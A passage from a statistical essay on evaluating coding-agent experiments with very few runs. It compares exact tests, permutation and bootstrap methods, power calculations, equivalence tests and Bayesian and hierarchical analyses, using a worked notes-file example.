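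Choi and colleagues instead recommend avoiding p-values, because fixing the total changes the p-value a great deal even though the evidence about the two arms stays nearly identical. They prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. Success rates of 80% and 20% make the engineer's ten results 6.9 times as probable as a shared rate of 50% does. This comparison is as favourable as possible to the notes hypothesis, because both of its rates come from the data.

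### The sign test for matched runs

The engineer ran five cycles, each with one run of each arm in random order. This design allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible assignments, instead of the 252 there would be if any five of the ten runs could go to one arm. The appropriate test for this design is the sign test, also known in this setting as the exact McNemar test.

The sign test uses only the three discordant pairs, because swapping the labels in the other two cycles would change nothing. If the notes file has no effect, the successful run in each discordant pair was equally likely to be in either arm. The notes arm had the success all three times, which would then have a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8.

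| Test | One-sided | Two-sided | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.103 | 0.206 | random assignment across all ten runs |
| Barnard | 0.055 | 0.109 | independent runs with one success rate per arm |
| Boschloo | 0.055 | 0.109 | same as Barnard |
| Mid-p | 0.054 | 0.107 | same as Fisher, with no guarantee |
| Sign test | 0.125 | 0.250 | random order within each cycle |

None of the tests reaches 0.05. The sign test has the largest p-value, but it is the only one that random assignment alone justifies in this experiment. Even if all five cycles had favoured the notes file, the sign test's p-value would have been 1/32 one-sided and 1/16 two-sided. The engineer would have needed at least six cycles to be able to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05 with this test.

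### Permutation tests for graded scores

A pass/fail grade treats a near miss the same as a run that achieved nothing. If the grader gives a score, a permutation test can use it. The experimenter calculates the difference between the arms' average scores, recalculates it for every possible way of dividing the runs between the two arms, and reports the share of divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

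Suppose three runs with notes pass 96%, 91% and 88% of a task's tests, and three without notes pass 90%, 74% and 70%. The scores with notes add up to 275. Of the 20 ways to choose three of these six scores, only two give a total at least that high (the actual one and 96 + 91 + 90 = 277), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. If the worst run had passed 10% of the tests instead of 70%, this p-value would be the same, but the p-value from a t-test, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, would change.

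Scores do not lower the minimum p-value, but they break ties. In Fisher's test on the notes file, 25 divisions tied with the real result. If the engineer had ranked all ten runs from worst to best, and divided them at random without cycles, a permutation test on the ranks could have given a p-value anywhere from 0.008 to 0.27. It would have been 0.008 if the failed run with notes was the best of the failures and the successful run without notes was the weakest success. It would have been 0.27 if the failed run with notes was the worst of all and the successful run without notes was the best. Because the same four successes against one can give such different p-values, it is worth recording scores when the grader can produce them.

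A permutation test checks whether the arms differ at all, which is slightly different from whether one has a higher average. If a notes file made an agent's good runs better and its bad runs worse, the test could detect a difference even though the average had not changed. This is a particular risk when the arms are of unequal size.

### The bootstrap with very few runs

Many researchers have used the bootstrap, which also avoids assuming a bell curve. It draws new samples from the observed runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once, and recalculates the difference between the arms each time. The spread of these differences is used to estimate how much the difference would vary across repeated experiments. With only a few runs, that spread tends to be too narrow.

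Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, ran into this problem before language-model agents were common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups appeared to come from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave a p-value of 0.0016.

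In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) deliberately compared an algorithm with itself, using five runs per group, and found a significant difference with both a t-test (p = 0.031) and the bootstrap. To find out how often this happens, they took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly split random selections of them into two equal groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The t-test's rate was only slightly above 5%. They found the bootstrap unsuitable below ten runs and advised against using it with fewer than 20.

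Resampling is also overconfident on the notes-file results. If the engineer resampled each arm, the notes arm would fail to come out ahead in only 3.3% of the resamples. Read as a p-value, that would indicate a significant benefit, but Fisher's test gives 10.3% for the same runs. The problem is worse for an arm with five successes in five runs, because every resample of it is also perfect.

### What a p-value leaves out

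The engineer wants to know how much the notes file helps and how likely the benefit is to be real, but a p-value of 0.103 measures neither. The engineer also can't use it as evidence that the notes file does nothing, since Fisher held that an experiment can disprove the hypothesis of no effect but never prove it. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* calls this a shocking admission, because it leaves no way to measure evidence in favour of a scientific law. It quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who compared Fisher's hypothesis to a coconut set up "to stand until it is hit".

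Exact methods can answer the first question well. Fay and Hunsberger recommend reporting a confidence interval that matches the test, so that it includes zero whenever the test finds no significant difference. One such method combines the Clopper–Pearson limits for the two arms. For the notes file, the observed benefit is 60 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from −20 to +95. This is much more useful to the engineer than the p-value of 0.103, because it shows that the file could make nearly the whole difference between failure and success, or could do some harm.

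The second question cannot be answered without a prior, and supporters of exact tests do not claim to answer it. Exact tests limit how often the procedure raises a false alarm, and their supporters expect a promising result to be repeated. In a 1926 passage quoted in *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), Fisher ignored results that did not reach the 0.05 level. He regarded a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach it. Under the 0.05 threshold, the notes file result would be ignored for now, though a larger experiment might change that. If the engineer had planned ten runs per arm from the start and seen eight successes against two, the same success rates as before, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.012.

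Repeating a test can also provide evidence of skill in a subject who makes mistakes. If the woman sorted all eight cups correctly in only two of ten separate tea tests, the result would still be hard to attribute to luck, since a guesser would do this at least twice less than 1% of the time. But Fisher insisted that the calculation include the eight unsuccessful tests, and an engineer who repeats an experiment until it works likewise has to count the earlier attempts.

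## The case for running enough or giving no verdict

Exact tests limit how often an experimenter declares a difference that doesn't exist, but not how often the experimenter misses a real one, which is common with few runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the fullest recent statement of the view that engineers should therefore determine the smallest difference that would change their decision, do enough runs to detect it, and otherwise return no verdict.

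### A lead that disappeared

Jarmak's main example comes from CodeProbe, a tool that turns a repository's past code changes into tasks for agents. On a family of five tasks, one agent configuration led another by an average of 0.054 after a single attempt at each task. A gap of 0.300 on one task contributed 0.060 to that average, more than the entire lead.

Jarmak then ran every task three times with each configuration. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task with the large gap, both configurations now scored 0.800 every time. The original lead came from one unusually low score for the weaker configuration. Jarmak limits the conclusion to these five tasks.

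### Setting the threshold first

An experiment should be able to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision, and Jarmak wants the engineer to write that difference down before the runs begin. Otherwise the engineer may be tempted to treat whatever difference appears as large enough. The engineer then estimates how much results vary and calculates how many runs are needed. If the budget doesn't cover that many, Jarmak advises deciding to narrow the claim or give no verdict before spending anything.

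Estimating the variation can take many runs. Jarmak repeats the advice of Colas and colleagues to use at least 20 pilot runs, which is twice as many as the engineer has in total. The variation is easier to estimate for pass/fail results, because it depends only on the success rate and is greatest at 50%. The engineer can therefore skip the pilot and assume a 50% success rate.

Researchers raised the same problem before coding agents existed. Jarmak cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It found that many of GLUE's test sets were too small to detect the slight improvements researchers were reporting. This left many of the reported rankings unsupported, though not necessarily wrong.

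### What five runs per arm can detect

Suppose the engineer had decided in advance to look for an improvement from a 20% success rate to 80%. As before, only scores of 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0, or their reverses, are significant in Fisher's two-sided test.

An arm with a true rate of 80% succeeds five times in five runs 32.8% of the time and four times 41.0% of the time. An arm with a true rate of 20% has the same probabilities of zero successes and one success. The power is therefore

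(0.328 × 0.328) + (0.328 × 0.410) + (0.410 × 0.328) = 0.376.

The reversed scores add almost nothing. The engineer would miss this very large improvement 62% of the time. Boschloo's one-sided test would raise the power to 51%. The sign test has no power here because five cycles are too few for it to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

### How many runs are enough

The usual formula for the number of runs treats the difference between two observed success rates as following a bell curve. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of that difference with *n* runs per arm is

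√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of experiments to clear that bar, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing rates of 80% and 20% takes 7 runs per arm, while distinguishing 60% and 40% takes 95. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and the same rule holds for whole benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes 9 suite passes per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

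The formula is unreliable for very small experiments. With 7 runs per arm, Fisher's test has only 45% power when the true rates are 80% and 20%. For rates of 90% and 10%, the formula gives 3 runs per arm, but with so few runs Fisher's two-sided test can never give a p-value below 0.05. It is better to calculate the exact power for experiments this small.

| Runs per arm | Power of Fisher's two-sided test, 80% against 20% |
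|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 7 | 45% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 81% |

Oddly, going from five runs per arm to six reduces the power. A lead of four successes is always significant with five runs per arm, but with six the better arm has to lead by five.

The engineer needs 12 runs per arm to have at least an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. At the MirrorCode prices quoted earlier, those 24 runs would cost about $6,000 for the smaller program and $62,400 for one of the largest. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% would take at least 190 runs in total, which would cost about $48,000 for the smaller program and $494,000 for the larger one.

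The same calculation can start from a fixed number of runs and give the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that an experiment of that size would detect with the chosen power, usually 80%. With five runs per arm, it is about 83 percentage points, for example 8% against 92%. An engineer who knew this in advance would probably not call the experiment a test of whether notes help.

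These calculations are easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a study with 288 matched starting points and three runs per arm at each. An early draft put the minimum detectable difference at 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut for adapting a standard power calculator to matched results. In an example comparing success rates of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gives 515 matched questions, but the correct number is 1,028.

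### Errors of size and sign

Low power also makes significant results misleading. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

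With five runs per arm, a significant result must show a gap of at least 80 points, whatever the true gap is.

| True success rates | True gap | Power | Average gap in significant results | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 74% | 89 points | almost none |
| 80% and 20% | 60 points | 38% | 86 points | 1 in 90,000 |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 15% | 84 points | 1 in 1,000 |
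| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 4.8% | 83 points | 1 in 29 |

With five runs per arm, fewer than one experiment in 20 would find a significant difference if the notes file raised the success rate from 40% to 60%. Each of those significant results would show a gap at least four times the true one, and about 1 in 29 would favour the agent without notes. If both rates were 50%, 2.1% of experiments would still find a significant difference. The average gap in the table hardly changes with the true gap, so a significant result from so few runs is very weak evidence of how much a component helps.

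Whether an experiment counts as small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's best-known example is a study with nearly 3,000 participants, which reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

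Gelman and Carlin therefore disagree with how Jarmak chooses a threshold. They would plan for the effect that outside evidence makes plausible, because the smallest important effect may be much larger than any likely effect. Suppose an expensive tool is worth buying only if it adds 60 points, but similar tools have added about 10. An experiment with only enough runs to detect a 60-point gain may miss a gain of 10, but that gain wouldn't change the decision. If the result is significant, though, it will probably be a large overestimate. An engineer can use Jarmak's threshold to choose the number of runs, and use a plausible effect to judge how far to trust a significant result.

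In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) argues that the idea of a sign error is incoherent and that people can learn the same lesson about exaggeration from simpler tools. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that can be significant. With five runs per arm it is 80 points, which is a good warning by itself. Gelman replied that he still recommends using both error measures regularly, although he rarely needs them himself because he seldom selects results by significance. The critical effect size is easier to calculate, but it doesn't show how often a significant result would have the wrong sign.

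### Power calculated from the result

The 38% power calculated above assumes success rates of 80% and 20%, the same rates the engineer observed. That calculation is useful if the engineer chose those rates before the experiment, but if they came from the results, it adds no information beyond the p-value.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, prove that for a standard test based on the bell curve, each p-value corresponds to a single value of "observed power", which is the power calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. A higher p-value always means lower observed power. For example, when the p-value is exactly 0.05, the observed power is about 50%, because under that assumption about half of all repeat experiments would find a larger effect and half a smaller one.

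Hoenig and Heisey show that, of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so is stronger evidence that an effect exists. Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion, treating a non-significant result with high observed power as good evidence that there is no effect.

Kotawala uses observed gaps more carefully. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, the ratio of questions needed to questions in the benchmark just restates the test result, and uses it to judge the size of the benchmark, not to decide which model is better.

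A power calculation can be valid even if it is made after the experiment. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating all such calculations as suspect, and Gelman and Carlin recommend them when the assumed effect comes from outside the data. For the notes file, the engineer could base the assumed effect on results from similar memory tools.

### "No difference detected" does not mean "equal"

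*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of language models' stored memories, shows how little a non-significant result can establish when power is low. A step meant to remove ambiguity changed the main score by 0.009 across 172 matched comparisons, but the minimum detectable difference was about 0.033. Detecting a change as small as 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many comparisons, so the step may have no effect or one too small for the study to detect.

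The 95% confidence interval for that change, from −0.014 to 0.033, already shows how uncertain the change is. Hoenig and Heisey prefer intervals for this purpose because a minimum detectable difference calculated after the experiment can mislead. In one of their examples, the observed effect is 2 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data don't rule out an effect that large, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting one and its result was not significant.

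To show that two arms are practically equal, an engineer needs an equivalence test. The engineer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus that margin, the engineer can reject a larger difference at the 5% level. Jarmak's rerun passes this test with a margin of 0.01, so the two configurations were practically equal on those five tasks for anyone who considers 0.01 negligible. The interval for the notes file, from −20 to +95 points, is far too wide to fit within any useful margin.

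Showing equivalence often takes more runs than finding a difference. If both arms succeed 50% of the time, an engineer needs about 108 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that their success rates are within 20 points of each other. The study of agent failures described above would need about 1,500 effective pairs for its 5-point margin.

### When a decision cannot wait

The engineer still has to ship the agent with or without the notes file. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) compare such choices to catching a bus. One bus gets a traveller to the station on time on 70% of trips and another on 67%, and the difference has a p-value of 0.6. If the buses are otherwise alike, the traveller should take the first. Vickers and colleagues argue that uncertainty should determine whether to collect more data, but is no reason to ignore the better estimate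 in the meantime.

Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers a company deciding whether to pay $10,000 for an innovation. The company's prior for the benefit is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. If an experiment estimates the benefit with a standard error of $100,000, the prior and the data carry equal weight, so the expected benefit is half the estimate. The company should therefore buy if the estimate exceeds $20,000, even though the estimate would have to reach $196,000 to be statistically significant.

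The same reasoning works well for the notes file. If the true success rates are 60% and 40%, choosing the arm with more successes after five runs per arm, and tossing a coin if they tie, picks the better arm 73% of the time. Waiting for a significant result would leave the engineer undecided in 95% of these experiments. A notes file also takes little effort to keep, so even a gain of five percentage points might justify it, but detecting a gain that small takes more than 1,500 runs per arm. Under Jarmak's rule, the engineer could almost never reach a verdict on a low-effort component with a modest benefit.

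Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, also rejects the idea that a study becomes worthless below 80% power. Each additional participant usually adds less information than the one before, so half the sample gives more than half the value. The power of Fisher's test doesn't follow this pattern at three to six runs per arm, but estimates still tend to become more precise as runs are added. One of Bacchetti's alternatives is to choose the sample size that minimizes total cost divided by the square root of the sample size. If every run costs the same, this means spending as much on runs as on setting up the experiment. An environment that cost $5,000 to build would justify about 20 runs at $251 each.

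Supporters of the no-verdict rule can accept all of this as advice about what to ship, because their rule concerns what the engineer may claim to have learned. After a 4–1 result, the engineer can sensibly keep the notes file and record that the comparison was inconclusive. Recording that "notes improve success by 60 points" would be a mistake, because colleagues may rely on that figure when they design the next agent. A team that keeps every apparent winner will also collect components that only add cost, especially if each one was the best of many variants.

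### Pooling small experiments later

Several small experiments can together answer a question that none could answer alone. In a 2008 debate, *In the Era of Systematic Reviews, Does the Size of an Individual Trial Still Matter?*, Guyatt and Mills argued that even very large medical trials seldom settle a question, and that combined analyses of many trials do so more often. They thought demands for adequate power did harm by preventing useful small trials. Diana Elbourne replied that a small trial can miss a worthwhile benefit or exaggerate one, and that either result may discourage the further trials a combined analysis needs.

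*The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials* (Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin, 2002) accepts the pooling argument only for rare diseases, and only when researchers explicitly plan to combine their results with those of similar trials. It also makes an exception for early trials that have enough power for a purpose other than comparing treatments. Its objection to other underpowered trials rests partly on what researchers owe to patients, which doesn't apply to agent runs, but a small agent experiment justified by pooling still needs a plan for combining the results.

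Nineteen experiments of the engineer's size would together provide the 95 runs per arm that the formula gives for rates of 60% and 40%. The average gap would be close to the true 20 points if every team reported its result, but about 77 points if teams reported only significant results, however many experiments were added. The teams would also need to test the same notes file with the same model and harness on comparable tasks, or their results might differ for reasons other than chance. Because providers often replace models, the teams would have to agree on the setup before the runs and finish while the model was still available.

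## The case for updating a stated prior

Bayesians hold that every run carries some information. Instead of classifying an experiment as significant or inconclusive, they work out how far the runs should move a belief the engineer wrote down beforehand. The result is a probability for every possible size of benefit, which the engineer can use to choose an arm now and as the prior for the next experiment.

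### Updating a success rate run by run

The usual prior for a success rate *p* is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives each rate a weight proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 1) gives every rate the same weight, so statisticians call it the uniform prior. The update has three steps:

1. Take the prior weight of each possible rate.
2. Multiply it by the probability of the observed results at that rate, which is *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f* for *s* successes and *f* failures.
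3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Multiplying powers of *p* adds their exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). The engineer adds 1 to *a* after each success and 1 to *b* after each failure.

| After cycle | With notes file | Average | Without notes file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 67% | Beta(1, 2) | 33% |
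| 2 | Beta(3, 1) | 75% | Beta(1, 3) | 25% |
| 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 60% | Beta(1, 4) | 20% |
| 4 | Beta(4, 2) | 67% | Beta(2, 4) | 33% |
| 5 | Beta(5, 2) | 71% | Beta(2, 5) | 29% |

The last row doesn't depend on the order of the results or on the engineer's reason for stopping after five cycles. This independence matters for sequential designs.

The posterior averages are closer to 50% than the observed rates of 80% and 20% because a uniform prior is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to each arm. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses this update to track how reliable an agent's skills are, calculates when moving the estimate toward the prior helps. With five runs and a uniform prior, the posterior average has a smaller expected squared error than the observed rate if the true rate is between 13% and 87%. Outside that range, the observed rate has the smaller error. This is a real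 limitation for agents, because they nearly always pass or nearly always fail many tasks.

A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior. The interval is 36% to 96% for the arm with notes and 4% to 64% for the arm without them. These are almost the same as the Wilson intervals.

### The probability that notes help

The two posteriors also give the probability that one arm's true rate is higher than the other's. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend estimating this by drawing a few thousand rates from each posterior and counting how often the first arm's rate is higher. For the notes file, we can also calculate it exactly. The probability that notes lower the success rate is 37/924, or 4%, so the probability that they raise it is 96%.

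Fisher's exact test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.103 for the same ten runs. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that explains the difference. The p-value equals the posterior probability that notes hurt under a prior slanted against notes, with one imaginary failure in the notes arm and one imaginary success in the other. Replacing this prior with a uniform prior for each arm is equivalent to adding a success to the notes arm and a failure to the other. So 37/924 is also the p-value that Fisher's test would give for five successes in six runs against one in six. With so few runs, adding these two imaginary results lowers the posterior probability that notes hurt from 10% to 4%.

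### Giving "no difference" its own probability

Under the uniform priors, the chance that both arms have exactly the same success rate is zero, and the chance that their rates differ by more than 20 percentage points is 64%. In half of those cases, the notes lower the success rate. Few engineers believe a text file is that likely to have so large an effect. Someone who has seen many plausible changes make no difference might instead give "no difference" a prior probability of 80% and use the uniform priors only for the remaining 20%.

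The Bayes factor measures how far the results should move that belief. To calculate it, the engineer averages the probability of the observed sequence over all the rates that each hypothesis allows:

- If the arms differ, each has its own rate, and the average probability is 1/30 for each arm, or 1/900 for both.
- If they don't differ, all ten runs share one rate, and the average probability of five successes and five failures in that order is 1/2,772.

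The Bayes factor is 2,772/900, or about 3.1, in favour of a difference. The prior odds of a difference were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 0.77, or a probability of 44%. An engineer who had started at 50% would now be at 75%.

With five successes against none, the Bayes factor would have been 77, and the same sceptic would have moved from 20% to 95%. One more success and one more failure have a large effect because a perfect split is very unlikely under a single shared rate.

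The 96% is the probability that notes help if the two rates differ at all, while the 44% is the probability that they differ. For the sceptic, the posterior probabilities are 56% for no difference, 42% for a benefit and 2% for harm. A benefit is 24 times as probable as harm, the same ratio as with uniform priors. The two engineers agree about the direction of any effect but disagree about whether a notes file is the kind of change that matters.

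### The prior on the rates

The sceptic still had to choose a prior for the case in which the arms differ. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) shows with medical data that this choice can matter more than the 80%. The paper compares independent uniform priors with a prior on the log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In the log-odds version, the difference between the arms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two rates average about 50%, one standard deviation is the difference between 38% and 62%. Moderate gaps are therefore common and enormous ones rare, and learning that one arm has a low rate makes a low rate more likely in the other.

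Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 comparisons from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had found no significant difference. The median Bayes factor in favour of "no difference" was 12.3 with uniform priors and 4.8 with the log-odds prior. The gap was widest when both groups' event rates were near zero. In a trial of blood-pressure control in pregnancy, 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. The Bayes factor for no difference was 12.3 with uniform priors, which many readers would call strong evidence, but only 1.2 with the log-odds prior, which is almost no evidence.

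The same choice changes the results for small agent experiments:

| Successes | Uniform priors | Log-odds prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 | 3.1 for a difference | 1.6 for a difference |
| 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 77 for a difference | 6.0 for a difference |
| 0 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 3.3 for no difference | 1.2 for no difference |

The last row is a good reason to prefer the log-odds prior for agents. If neither arm ever completes a task, the task is probably too hard to show whether notes make a difference. But under uniform priors, ten failures are slightly stronger evidence for "no difference" than the engineer's 4–1 result is for a difference. Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds prior as the default. Under that prior, the sceptic's probability of a difference after the 4–1 result is 29% instead of 44%, and even a perfect 5–0 split raises it only to 60%.

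The engineer also matched the runs in cycles, and a Bayesian analysis can use this pairing. The run with notes won all three discordant pairs. With a uniform prior on the share of discordant pairs that runs with notes win, the probability that this share is above one half is 15/16 (94%). The Bayes factor in favor of a difference is 2. *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions* (2007) compares this approach with one that uses all the pairs, and finds the two essentially equivalent in its examples, though not in general.

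### Do Bayesian intervals work with three runs?

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often different intervals contain the true success rate. The "CLT" in their title is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook bell-curve interval for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates from the uniform distribution and simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 data points). They repeated this set of 80,000 simulated evaluations five times.

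The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate far too rarely in small samples. Even with 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5%. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the target at every size, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. With three runs the average coverage is simple enough to calculate exactly:

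| 95% interval | Average coverage with 3 runs, all true rates equally likely |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 50% |
| Bootstrap | 50% |
| Wilson | 96% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% |

The main simulation gave the Bayesian interval an advantage because the true rates came from the same distribution as the prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. In the more informative additional simulations, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from much narrower distributions, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%. With the narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow. This problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

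With five runs and a true rate of 80%, the method's coverage is 94%, the same as the Wilson interval's. But its interval always excludes a rate of 100%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After five successes in five runs, for example, the interval extends from 54% to 99.6%. An engineer who suspects that an agent always succeeds on a task can avoid this problem by using a one-sided bound or an interval made of the most probable rates.

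Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single agent, and prefer the Bayesian one for comparing two. The usual alternative for the odds ratio, an interval based on Fisher's test, was infinitely wide in 43.5% of the simulated comparisons with three data points per model and 17% of those with ten. With uniform priors, the engineer's 95% interval for the benefit of notes runs from roughly −5 to +80 points, which is narrower than the exact interval of −20 to +95. For matched experiments, they advise analyzing the results as pairs. When questions come in related groups, a Bayesian model of the groups was the only method they tested that had the right coverage at all four sample sizes.

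The dispute between frequentists and Bayesians has little practical effect on intervals. Arawjo uses the term "confidence interval" throughout evalstats, while acknowledging that some are technically credible intervals.

### Borrowing from related tasks

A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data. It assumes that the success rates of related tasks come from one shared distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. The estimate for each task is then a compromise between its own results and the common average. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) gives the weight on a method's own average as

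λ = (*R*/σ²) / (*R*/σ² + 1/τ²),

where *R* is the number of repeats, σ² is the variance between repeats and τ² is the variance between the methods' true averages. With few, noisy repeats λ is close to zero, and the estimate stays near the common average.

Suppose the engineer had based a shared prior of Beta(6, 4) on earlier experiments with similar tasks, with an average of 60% and the weight of ten runs. Four successes in five would then give an estimate of 10/15, or 67%, and one success in five would give 7/15, or 47%. The gap between the arms would shrink from 60 points to 20.

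The best-known version of this approach for AI evaluations is AISI's *HiBayES*. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether letting an AI model reason for longer improved its results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, an AI model passed either every attempt or none, so a statistical model with a separate success rate for each task predicted the data better than one without. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped the older o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

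Luettgau and colleagues present the hierarchical model as a method for experiments with little data. It does suit individual tasks with little data, but they could estimate the shared distribution because the whole dataset had 11,650 observations. The engineer has one task and two arms, so there are no other tasks from which to estimate a shared distribution. A hierarchical model becomes useful once a team has run many small experiments and kept the results.

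One of their rules is unsafe in small experiments. They treat two models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. Three successes in five runs give an interval from about 22% to 88%, which contains the interval of about 60% to 78% from 70 successes in 100 runs. The two agents would therefore count as equivalent, although the first could be far worse.

More recent work shows that pooling can make model rankings more reliable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted hierarchical models to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured how reliably each evaluation design ranks AI models, on a scale where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between them. For ranking models across varied work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44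 to 0.75.

Hardy and colleagues also warn that if two groups of agents share no tasks, harnesses or models, a hierarchical model will still produce a comparison between them, but that comparison comes from the prior, not the data. The gain from pooling depends on how much the tasks have in common. *HSPR* (2026) estimates scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, from a small share of its tasks by grouping tasks on which earlier agents had the same pattern of results. The full set of 2,294 tasks formed about 276 groups, so each result was informative about several other tasks. A smaller set of 500 tasks formed 426 groups, so most tasks were alone in their group and pooling helped less.

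A hierarchical analysis also prevents an experimenter from counting repeated runs of a task as new tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. The standard error of the average is 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives 2.5 points.

### Belief and decision

To choose an arm, the engineer also needs to know how much each mistake would lose. With uniform priors, the expected benefit of the notes file is 43 percentage points (71% − 29%, before rounding). There is a small chance that the file hurts, so keeping it has an expected loss of 0.4 points, compared with 43 points for dropping it. If both arms cost the same to run and maintain, the engineer should keep the notes file without waiting for a significant result.

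A sceptic with an 80% prior for "no difference" should also keep the notes. The expected benefit falls to 19 points but is still positive, and keeping the notes loses nothing if they make no difference. Any prior that is symmetric between the two arms favours the arm with more successes.

A cost changes this. If a success is worth *V* and the notes file adds *c* to the cost of each run, the engineer should keep it only if

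*V* × expected benefit > *c*.

If a notes file raised the cost of a $251 run by 20%, roughly the increase Gloaguen and colleagues found for context files, *c* would be about $50. With uniform priors, the notes file is then worth keeping if a success is worth more than about $120. With the sceptic's prior, the threshold is about $270. If a success is worth $200, someone with uniform priors should keep the file and the sceptic should drop it, even though both have seen the same ten runs.

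Whether notes are worth using depends on how much they might help and what they cost, as well as on the probability that they help. A change that is 96% likely to help by one point may not be worth $50 a run, while one with a 42% chance of helping by 40 points may well be.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

The main objection to this view is that with five runs per arm, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. The table below shows the notes-file results under five priors. In the last two, the arms' rates average 50% and the benefit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

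| Prior | Probability that notes help | Expected benefit | Value of a success that justifies $50 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for each arm | 96% | 43 points | $120 |
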